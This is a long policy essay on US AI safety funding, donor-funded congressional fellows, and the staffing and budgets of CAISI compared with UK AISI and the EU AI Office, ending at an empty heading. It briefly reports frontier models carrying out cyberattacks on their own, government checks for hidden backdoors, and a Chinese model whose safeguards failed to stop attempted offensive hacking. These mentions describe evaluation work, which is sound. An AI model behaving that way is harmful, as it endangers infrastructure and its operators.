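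Grantmakers defend their choices partly by saying they can learn little from results. Advocacy is harder to measure than malaria prevention, where a charity can count cases. An advocacy group can count meetings, but a bill may fail for reasons unrelated to the group or pass without its help. One fund manager told Green-Lowe that good cost-effectiveness estimates were so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. Another grantmaker worried that groups would respond to a target for meetings by booking hundreds of useless ones.

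*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* gives a first-hand account of the same difficulty. The writer assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and learned mostly from senior grantmakers and from thinking about the problems in the abstract, and hardly anything from how the grants turned out.

Green-Lowe agreed that feedback was weak but drew the opposite conclusion, that if grantmakers can't learn politics from their grants, they should hire people who already know it. By his count, the main AI safety funders had the equivalent of 19 staff with a research background and five with political experience. He also wanted written scoring criteria, with points for things like accepted edits to bills, so that applicants would know what funders wanted.

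A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy's relevant teams had only about ten people and already consulted plenty of policy experts. That is a fair point about a small team, but outside advice is easier to ignore than a colleague's. The difficulty of measuring results also does little to justify funders' present balance between research and lobbying, because it is, if anything, harder to tell whether a paper on AI governance changed a policy than whether a lobbyist did.

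US tax law gives funders a better reason to avoid nonprofits that can lobby without strict limits. Donors can't deduct gifts to them, and many foundations can't easily fund them. Open Philanthropy mentioned this when it rejected CAIP. It also doubted the group's political skill and thought its lobbying record, though better than expected, wasn't strong enough.

CAIP's record is mixed. It got three congressional offices to accept edits to draft bills, and a former employee thought the edits made those bills meaningfully safer. The same person admitted that CAIP had hired too quickly, that two of its founding members had left early, and that nobody knows how much it achieved. Green-Lowe was asking for money when he began the series, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But CAIP's faults don't show that funders have the right balance between research and advocacy, and he was probably right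 that they had funded too little advocacy.

The rejection letters he published matter more for the question of talent. Open Philanthropy wrote that several advocacy organisations were doing great work and that there were "not enough donors to fund them all". Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, told him much the same about AI policy in general. So in 2025, advocacy looked short of money while experienced political staff in Washington were looking for jobs. More fellowships would not have eased that funding constraint.

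### Who pays the fellows

Fellows work for legislators and agencies, but private donors pay for them. Politico reported critically on Horizon's use of this arrangement in 2023. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the charge that fellows bring their donors' priorities into the offices that write the law.

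Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures on its giving, so the money effectively came from one source. Many effective altruists support limits on the export of advanced chips to China. The Examiner found one fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

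Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers. The link to industry is the donor, Open Philanthropy, which was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* But "industry" poorly describes these interests. Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that American firms are not short of high-end chips.

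Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct all of the fellows' work. It placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays opposing heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

This is a good answer to the claim that donors direct the fellows, but a weaker one to the concern that donors influence Congress indirectly. The Examiner found no instance of donors directing fellows, and a senator worried about China might well have written the same bill alone. But a donor who pays for experts on AI and biotechnology makes Congress more likely to spend time on those subjects, whatever the experts think. The choice of fellows also matters, even without an ideological test, because a programme's recruiting networks affect who applies. And an office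 whose only technical adviser comes from a donor-funded programme has nobody on its own payroll who can give a second opinion.

The criticism does not seem to have slowed Horizon down, and donors still pay its fellows' salaries. Applications across its programmes more than tripled in a year. For 2026 it planned one or two fellowship rounds, at least three career workshops and a second round of a network for AI policy leaders. It ran its August 2026 workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and this collaboration should help it recruit beyond effective altruist circles.

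### A handful of funders

These worries would be smaller if AI safety funding came from many sources. Green-Lowe named five grantmakers that together account for the vast majority of it: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half probably comes from Open Philanthropy alone.

One couple's preferences can therefore decide what kinds of policy work exist. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, according to *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a forum page by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Open Philanthropy can recommend such projects to other donors, but few of those donors are large. A conservative lobbyist with good Republican contacts may have trouble finding a paid position even if the field lacks such people.

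The five funders' judgements are also less independent than their number suggests. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained a decision about CAIP by writing, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." If several funders ask the same few people in Washington, one unfavourable opinion can cost an organisation most of its potential income.

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. That could end the shortage of money for advocacy quite quickly. It would do less to spread influence, because most of the new donors depend on the same few people for advice on where to give.

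## Expert staff inside government and what they make possible

A government without its own AI experts has to rely on companies' claims about what their new models can do. Fellows in Congress can explain bills and think tanks can write them, but neither can test the models. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects American infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a much bigger budget for CAISI.

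### What a briefing leaves out

Suppose a company tells an official that its new model solved only 3 of 20 hacking tasks, or 15%. An expert would first ask how many times the model tried each task, because a hacker can usually try ten times. If the model had one attempt at each task, and every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts at a task would succeed about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But if the model always solves the same three easy tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts won't help. The company would report 15% in both cases, so the official needs someone who knows to ask for the results on each task.

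The expert would also ask what tools the company gave the model, because the same model can do far more with good supporting software. The Institute for Progress says evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was faulty. Scores can be too high or too low, and an official who took every alarming score at face value would sometimes restrict a harmless model.

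In-house experts can also choose tests that a company has little reason to run. A government may want to know whether a Chinese model contains a hidden backdoor, or whether a spy could exploit an AI system already running on a classified network. The Institute for Progress thinks companies test general ability well enough already, so it would assign few of CAISI's staff to that work. It also finds that policymakers rarely get briefings on advanced AI, because too few experts are available, and that the briefings they do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

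Contractors can do much of the testing. The Institute for Progress allows for some in its budget, and expects other departments to help with tests that involve nuclear or biological weapons. But somebody in government still has to decide which tests to buy and notice when a report is poor. A contractor that also sells its services to AI companies has a reason to judge them leniently. Contracts can also take months to arrange, whereas CAISI's director was in technical meetings with Anthropic within about a week of the White House's first response to Mythos.

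The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department and run by an outside organisation. It could probably hire more flexibly than an agency, but Commerce would still need a few people who could tell the centre what to study.

### Staff, money, computers, access and authority

A government can have some parts of technical capacity and lack others. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists plan for a much larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, deals separately with staff, money, secure computing and legal authority. A fifth part is access to the models, which often depends on AI companies.

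More funding doesn't always let an agency hire more experts. A House bill to put CAISI into law would limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody yet knew the right number.

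How much computing power the government needs depends on the test. Sending questions to a company's model over the internet takes very little. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the government then has to run the model itself. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, or 1% to 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train one large Llama model. Security is the harder problem, because a foreign intelligence service would want to steal the weights. The plan puts set-up costs at $155 million to $275 million, much of that presumably for a secure facility, and running costs at $67 million to $155 million a year.

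Authority can mean a legal power to demand access or stop a release. It can also mean that decision-makers have to listen, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few dozen | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | About 50 in McAleese's 2025 count |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
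| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Can demand access by law |
| Power over a release | None of its own | None | Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer |

The figures for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are its own. CAISI's headcount has to be inferred. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. McAleese counted about 135 people across the three bodies, including 50 technical staff at UK AISI and 50 people at the EU AI Office, which leaves at most 35 for CAISI. His figure for UK AISI is half the number it now reports, so his other two figures may also be low.

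Published comparisons of the budgets differ mainly in whether they include the loan. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI and put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, counted only the $10 million from Congress and put the ratio at about eight to one. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. CAISI may therefore have lost a third of its money just as officials started to pay attention to its subject.

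In autumn 2026 an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old name is still widely used. Its official duties remain modest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, assessments of foreign models and help with voluntary standards.

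### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned it. A limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write simple standards, but its staff would have little time for companies or other governments. A version that could do all the tasks would cost $84 million.

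Staff account for most of the cost. The Institute for Progress estimated about $350,000 a person by taking a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover benefits and agency overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people, with nothing left for other expenses.

CAISI can't spend its whole budget on staff, however. The Institute for Progress adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Each person therefore accounts for about $454,000 of the budget (350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). The last column below applies those proportions to other budgets, so it is accurate only if they stay the same.

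| Yearly budget | Origin of the figure | People, if staff cost everything | People, with other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus the loan | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to put CAISI into law | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | Limited version | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | Full version | 240 | 185 |
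| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 286 | 220 |

In the full version, developing tests and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Monitoring the field and running the tests costs $13.7 million, and sharing the findings with companies and other governments costs $10.2 million. Another $3.5 million would bring outside research into government. These items add up to $52 million, and the rest of the budget pays for managers, support staff, contracts, computing and overheads.

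The Institute for Progress's total of $84 million is close to UK AISI's budget, but that is weak confirmation because the institute interviewed people at testing organisations and compared the staffing in its estimate with UK AISI's. The estimate also assumes that most tests will last for years once built, freeing engineers for other work. That seems optimistic when models improve fast enough to make a hard test easy within a year or two. On the other hand, the estimate budgets the same high salary for an office administrator as for a scientist, which raises the total.

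The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a bigger government doesn't have more models to test, and CAISI and its British counterpart study mostly the same ones.

The $84 million does not include the large cost of building the secure facility in the Federation of American Scientists' plan. The allowance for computing, about $6 million a year, would not cover it, so a CAISI with 185 people could still be unable to examine a model's weights safely.

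Some of the money could come without a new vote in Congress. NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and the Institute for Progress thinks managers can move about 70% of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take 9% of that flexible part. Other laboratories would lose that money, but because managers could move it, CAISI's small budget is partly the administration's choice. Members of the U.S. House (2026) noted in April that Congress had given NIST $55 million for all its AI work, of which CAISI got $10 million.

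The bill in the table would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

### Good advice that nobody had to take

Transformer's account of 2026 suggests that CAISI had very little influence even when its experts had something to say, so a lack of expertise was probably not its main problem. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a contest among people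 with access to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former White House adviser on AI and several business leaders.

Many people considered CAISI's staff among the best technical experts in Washington, so a lack of talent was not obviously the problem. The staff included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. But no law required officials or companies to take their advice. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also supports much of the field that wants a stronger CAISI, but this gives Transformer no clear reason to understate CAISI's influence.

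Other agencies may have supplied expertise that outsiders couldn't see. Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House that an executive order of 2 June 2026 assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency has deep expertise in hacking and may well be better placed than CAISI to judge that risk. CAISI's absence from the final decision therefore doesn't prove that nobody competent advised on it, though it does show that experts in one office may not be heard in another.

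The administration also made CAISI's work harder to use. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, because researchers and businesses had used its reports on weaknesses in Chinese models.

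The stop can't have covered everything, because NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) also cites a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. It criticizes CAISI for no longer reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, so CAISI can test those models without permission. With American companies, it needs their cooperation to test and then the White House's consent to publish.

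CAISI's position had probably weakened further by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings the industry disliked, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. The head of NIST was running CAISI as a second job after the previous directors had left, and Christiano had left as well, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post from August. So the praise CAISI's staff received in July may already be out of date.

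### How UK AISI gets a hearing

UK AISI can't block a model either, yet it seems to have far more influence than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies give UK AISI their models before release, and some let it see their development process. UK AISI offers these companies skilled testing that they would otherwise have to buy or do themselves.

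UK AISI's staff also have better connections in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings reach regulators that do have legal powers. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

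This is decent evidence that an expert office can be useful without regulatory powers. It doesn't isolate which advantage matters most, because UK AISI has more staff, money and computing power than CAISI, and a more attentive prime minister. The lists of vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure, because companies decide what to put in their reports and CAISI may have shared findings privately. Still, two competing companies credited UK AISI and not CAISI, which is hard to attribute to chance.

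UK AISI's influence is limited because it can do little if a company that expects an embarrassing result refuses to hand over its model or ignores the institute's advice. Britain also made none of the models in question. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what UK AISI does, because the leading companies are American.

### Staff for the bills in Congress

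CAISI still has no law of its own. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give it one in June, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three later, more ambitious bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would create quite different jobs.

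The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. If five companies each needed a team of ten, the 50 evaluators would cost about $23 million a year with the allowances above, more than twice what Congress gives CAISI now. Teams of 20 would cost about $45 million. These team sizes are guesses, and they leave out the staff who would write safety standards and set limits on how quickly a company's models may improve. Even 50 evaluators would probably mean doubling CAISI's staff.

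Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, which leaves some time to recruit. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, and most of the people advising on the first use of that power would be current CAISI staff.

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's models. MONITOR would also require government approval before release. With private testers, the government would need fewer staff, but the country would still need about as many testers. Three organisations that each kept a team able to test every leading model might together need more people than one government team. But they could pay more than an agency and could recruit from the consulting firms where Schons and colleagues found people with the right technical skills.

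A regulator that relies on private testers still needs experts to license them, read their reports and settle disputes with developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass tests before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. That seems right for now, though the case for private testers would be stronger if there were many more companies.

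The FRONTIER Act's history shows how easily legislators can create duties without providing the staff to carry them out. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the federal scale, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The version that Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July didn't mention CAISI and gave the work to a new under secretary, who would have had 180 days to write rules on company safety plans, license private testers and set up confidential incident reporting. The forum post on the bill found no funding and no special hiring authority for the new office. The under secretary would therefore spend much of the 180 days looking for staff. Trahan has since revised the bill.

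Other proposals would add directly to CAISI's workload. The Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted one that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Demand for private testers is already rising without any new law, because the White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### The Commission's new powers

The European Commission has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict or recall one that poses a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work for the Commission. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

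The European Commission needs more staff than UK AISI does for the same tests. UK AISI can tell a company informally that something looks wrong, and the company can fix it the same week. But to fine a company or take its model off the market, the Commission needs evidence that will survive a court challenge from a developer that knows the model much better. It therefore needs people who can run the tests, document them and defend the methods, and lawyers who understand the results.

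The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which should help with the shortage of testers. The Commission's own staff still have to decide which models to investigate and what would count as a violation. The AI Office has much stronger powers than UK AISI, but if McAleese's count of about 50 people is roughly right, it has perhaps a third to a half as many staff, and only some of them will be able to test a model.

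## Why governments struggle to hire and keep AI experts

An AI researcher who leaves a company to test models for the US government usually takes a large pay cut and waits months to start. The researcher may also have to sell shares in the old employer, and can lose the new job within days for political reasons. Agencies can work around most of these problems, but each workaround excludes some people or some work.

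*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the rules in detail. It covers emergencies in which the government would need outside experts within days or weeks. Hiring that quickly is harder than ordinary recruitment, but most of the same rules apply to both.

### The pay ceiling

When the Institute for Progress drew up its budget for CAISI, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200. Agencies can often add a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year a recruit agrees to stay, which would bring the total to as much as $244,000 a year. Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), an official report to President Biden, admitted that the government cannot match private pay for technical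 roles.

Some agencies have special authority to pay more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directed agencies to use such powers to hire technical AI staff faster. But those powers also have ceilings, and the memorandum provided no new money.

An agency with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more experts and better-paid ones. On the Institute for Progress's assumptions, CAISI's money from Congress would support about 14 people at $300,000 each, instead of 22 at the ordinary pay ceiling. The actual drop in staff would be smaller, because rent and computing costs don't rise with salaries. For work that few people can do well, the smaller team might still be the better choice.

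### Six months to a year before the first day

Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A Secret security clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year.

Recruits who need a higher-level security clearance wait roughly six months to a year if the agency hires and clears them at the same time, and nine to 18 months if it does one after the other. Few people with other offers will wait that long. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants or discourage them from applying, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

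CAISI can avoid some of this delay because much of its testing is unclassified. A tester can start by probing a company's model over the internet and get a clearance later. But testers need a clearance before they can work on the classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, which Trump assigned to the Treasury and two security agencies in June.

These delays also make the deadlines in some bills unrealistic. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have given a new office 180 days to write rules and license private testers. Since each hire takes three to six months, the office's first technical recruits would have arrived somewhere between the midpoint and the end of that period.

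Many hiring managers also can't judge technical skill. A personnel officer may well rate a database administrator with 12 years' experience above someone who has spent three years running experiments on language models, because the officer can't tell whether the experiments were any good. In 2024 the Biden administration planned a four-month pilot course for federal recruiters to address this problem.

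Agencies also received "direct hire authority" for AI jobs, which let them skip the formal rating and ranking of candidates. Roughly 30% of adverts for AI and related jobs used it in the first few months. Skipping these steps saves time, but hiring well then depends even more on whether the manager can recognise a good applicant.

### Shares in the old company

Researchers at AI companies often hold shares or stock options. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. An official can usually comply by selling the shares or by staying out of the matter.

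A government model tester who owns OpenAI shares will probably have to sell the shares. Recusal is awkward because it would rule out testing OpenAI's models, and testing Anthropic's could also be a conflict of interest, since a bad result for Anthropic might well raise the value of OpenAI shares.

The cost of selling shares to take a government job depends on how fast they would have grown. If a researcher has $1 million in shares that would probably gain 20% in the next year, and an ordinary investment would gain 5%, selling costs about $150,000 in expected gains. A 60-day government appointment at the top of the ordinary pay scale would pay about $45,000. The sacrifice is easier to justify for a job that lasts several years, because the recruit has more time to do useful work.

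Conflict-of-interest rules are needed because a tester with a large stake in a company could profit by being lenient with it. But the rules most affect people who have recently built advanced models, the same people a testing office most wants to hire. Restrictions on former officials can also limit what recruits may do in their next job, even after a short appointment.

### Ways round the ordinary rules

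The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judged three hiring routes the most promising for outside experts. Some appointments can include special pay.

| Route | What it allows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | A university or nonprofit lends an employee and can share the cost | For-profit companies can't take part |
| Expert or consultant appointment | An agency takes on someone from a company for a limited time | The expert can't do work that regular staff already do |
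| Schedule A | An agency hires outside the usual competition, with broad duties | The old employer can't share the cost |
| Special pay | An agency exceeds the ordinary scale or adds a bonus | Other ceilings apply, and the agency has to find the money |

A Berkeley professor could join CAISI under the IPA for a year or two, keep their university salary and return afterwards, but an OpenAI engineer couldn't. CAISI might hire the engineer as a consultant, but because its own staff already test models, the engineer might have to advise on the tests rather than run them. Consulting becomes less useful as an office hires more testers. Schedule A would let the engineer do the testing, for government pay.

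The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that Congress create a new hiring authority for AI security experts or open the IPA to companies. Opening the IPA would give agencies access to more qualified people, but an AI company might then pay part of the salary of someone who tests its rivals' models. The institute accepts that this would require safeguards against undue influence. A new authority under which the government paid the whole salary would avoid the problem, but it would attract fewer people.

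Companies can also lend expertise without anyone joining the government. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the National Security Agency and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help test and secure commercial models. This brings in skilled people quickly, but the agency still needs its own experts who can disagree with them.

### How Britain hired faster

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That autumn, Hogarth reported that the responsible department had only one full-time researcher in advanced AI when he arrived. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, which also began in 2023, has a few dozen staff in total.

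Britain has hired AI experts without matching company salaries. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, partly by adding an allowance to the ordinary civil-service salary. In dollars, that is fairly close to the US government's pay ceiling, although it is more competitive in London than in San Francisco.

The institute probably gained more from the people who did the hiring. Its research director, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Candidates could talk to recruiters who understood their work and already knew many of the researchers the institute wanted. The British civil service is also open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, whereas most US federal jobs require American citizenship.

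No one seems to have published a direct comparison of how long the two institutes take to hire, so the evidence that UK AISI recruits faster is mainly its larger headcount. That headcount also partly reflects its much larger budget, which could pay for 100 technical staff. But its record does show that a government can recruit from frontier AI companies without matching their pay.

### The Talent Surge and the 2025 cuts

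The United States made its first large attempt in October 2023, when President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge". Agencies and special recruitment programmes hired at least 172 people in the first five months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Agencies planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 and said they needed another 350 on top of that. (These figures exclude the Defense Department, which had plans for thousands.)

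Many people applied despite the low pay, though it may have kept away those with the best offers elsewhere. The US Digital Service, a team of senior technologists at the White House, attracted 507 applicants with AI or related expertise and expected to hire eight such people by May 2024, or 1.6% of the number who applied. Two other programmes received over 2,500 applications in two weeks.

The hires were also less specialised than the programme's name suggests. The total covers "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which include product managers, lawyers and technical recruiters as well as people who build and test models. Many of the hires were meant to help agencies use AI to improve their services. The report doesn't show how many could have tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities.

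Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and large cuts to the federal workforce followed. The first people dismissed were mainly probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and have weaker job protection. They would have included many people who had joined through the Talent Surge. There seems to be no full count of how many of those people left.

Fortune reported in February 2025 that staff cuts threatened the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure, and the head of NIST had left at the start of the year. Kelly wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. She had reason to praise her own staff, but if she was roughly right, they would have been hard to replace from elsewhere in government.

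The cuts also hit the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), found that OPM's headcount fell by 1,052, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, from about 3,000 to fewer than 2,000. Of those who left, 57% had at least 11 years of service, most took an offer to resign, and only 10% were formally laid off.

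### Tech Force

OPM nevertheless launched a recruitment drive, Tech Force, in December 2025. It hires early-career technologists for two years and aimed to recruit 1,000 people in its first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives figures on the drive's progress.

| 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| April | OPM begins to offer candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom 10 have started work |
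| June | About 60 at work |
| Mid-November | About 500 at work |

By May, OPM had found 200 people whom agencies wanted, but 95% of them had yet to start, so the delay was in getting them into their jobs. After June, about 440 people started in roughly five months, or nearly 90 a month. At that pace, Tech Force would reach 1,000 people in about May 2027, a year and a half after its launch.

Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding recruits took too long even after Tech Force had supplied them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. This rule gives eligible veterans an advantage when they apply for federal jobs. Waterman was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post, which may discourage other managers from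 describing their hiring problems in public.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November that the programme was "going really well". That is generous for a programme at half its goal, though 500 people in under a year is far more than the Talent Surge reported for its first five months. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the Talent Surge counted people by type of job and included some senior people.

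Most Tech Force posts involve general software work. An engineer who rebuilds an agency's payment system may save a lot of public money but doesn't improve the government's ability to test advanced AI. Some recruits could learn to test it, but a two-year post leaves little time. A recruit who waited six months for a security clearance would spend a quarter of the post unable to do classified work.

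### Four days at the head of CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns had the background the office needed, but within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

There are two accounts of what happened. According to the one in the Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department selected Fall while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction", but gave no reason.

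Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic and that some senior figures had not known in advance that he had the job. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

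The accounts differ mainly on who made the decision and why. They are otherwise largely compatible, since someone in the first week of a job is usually still completing paperwork, and a department can select a new director because the White House has told it to. The Post's version seems more likely because it explains the timing and the Commerce Department offered no competing explanation. The Associated Press later wrote that the division had hired and then fired its director within days, according to ABC News.

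Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. If so, selling the shares satisfied the ethics rules but did not remove the political suspicion.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department had not said so in April when it announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director". Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November, nearly 16 weeks later.

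### What the next candidate has to consider

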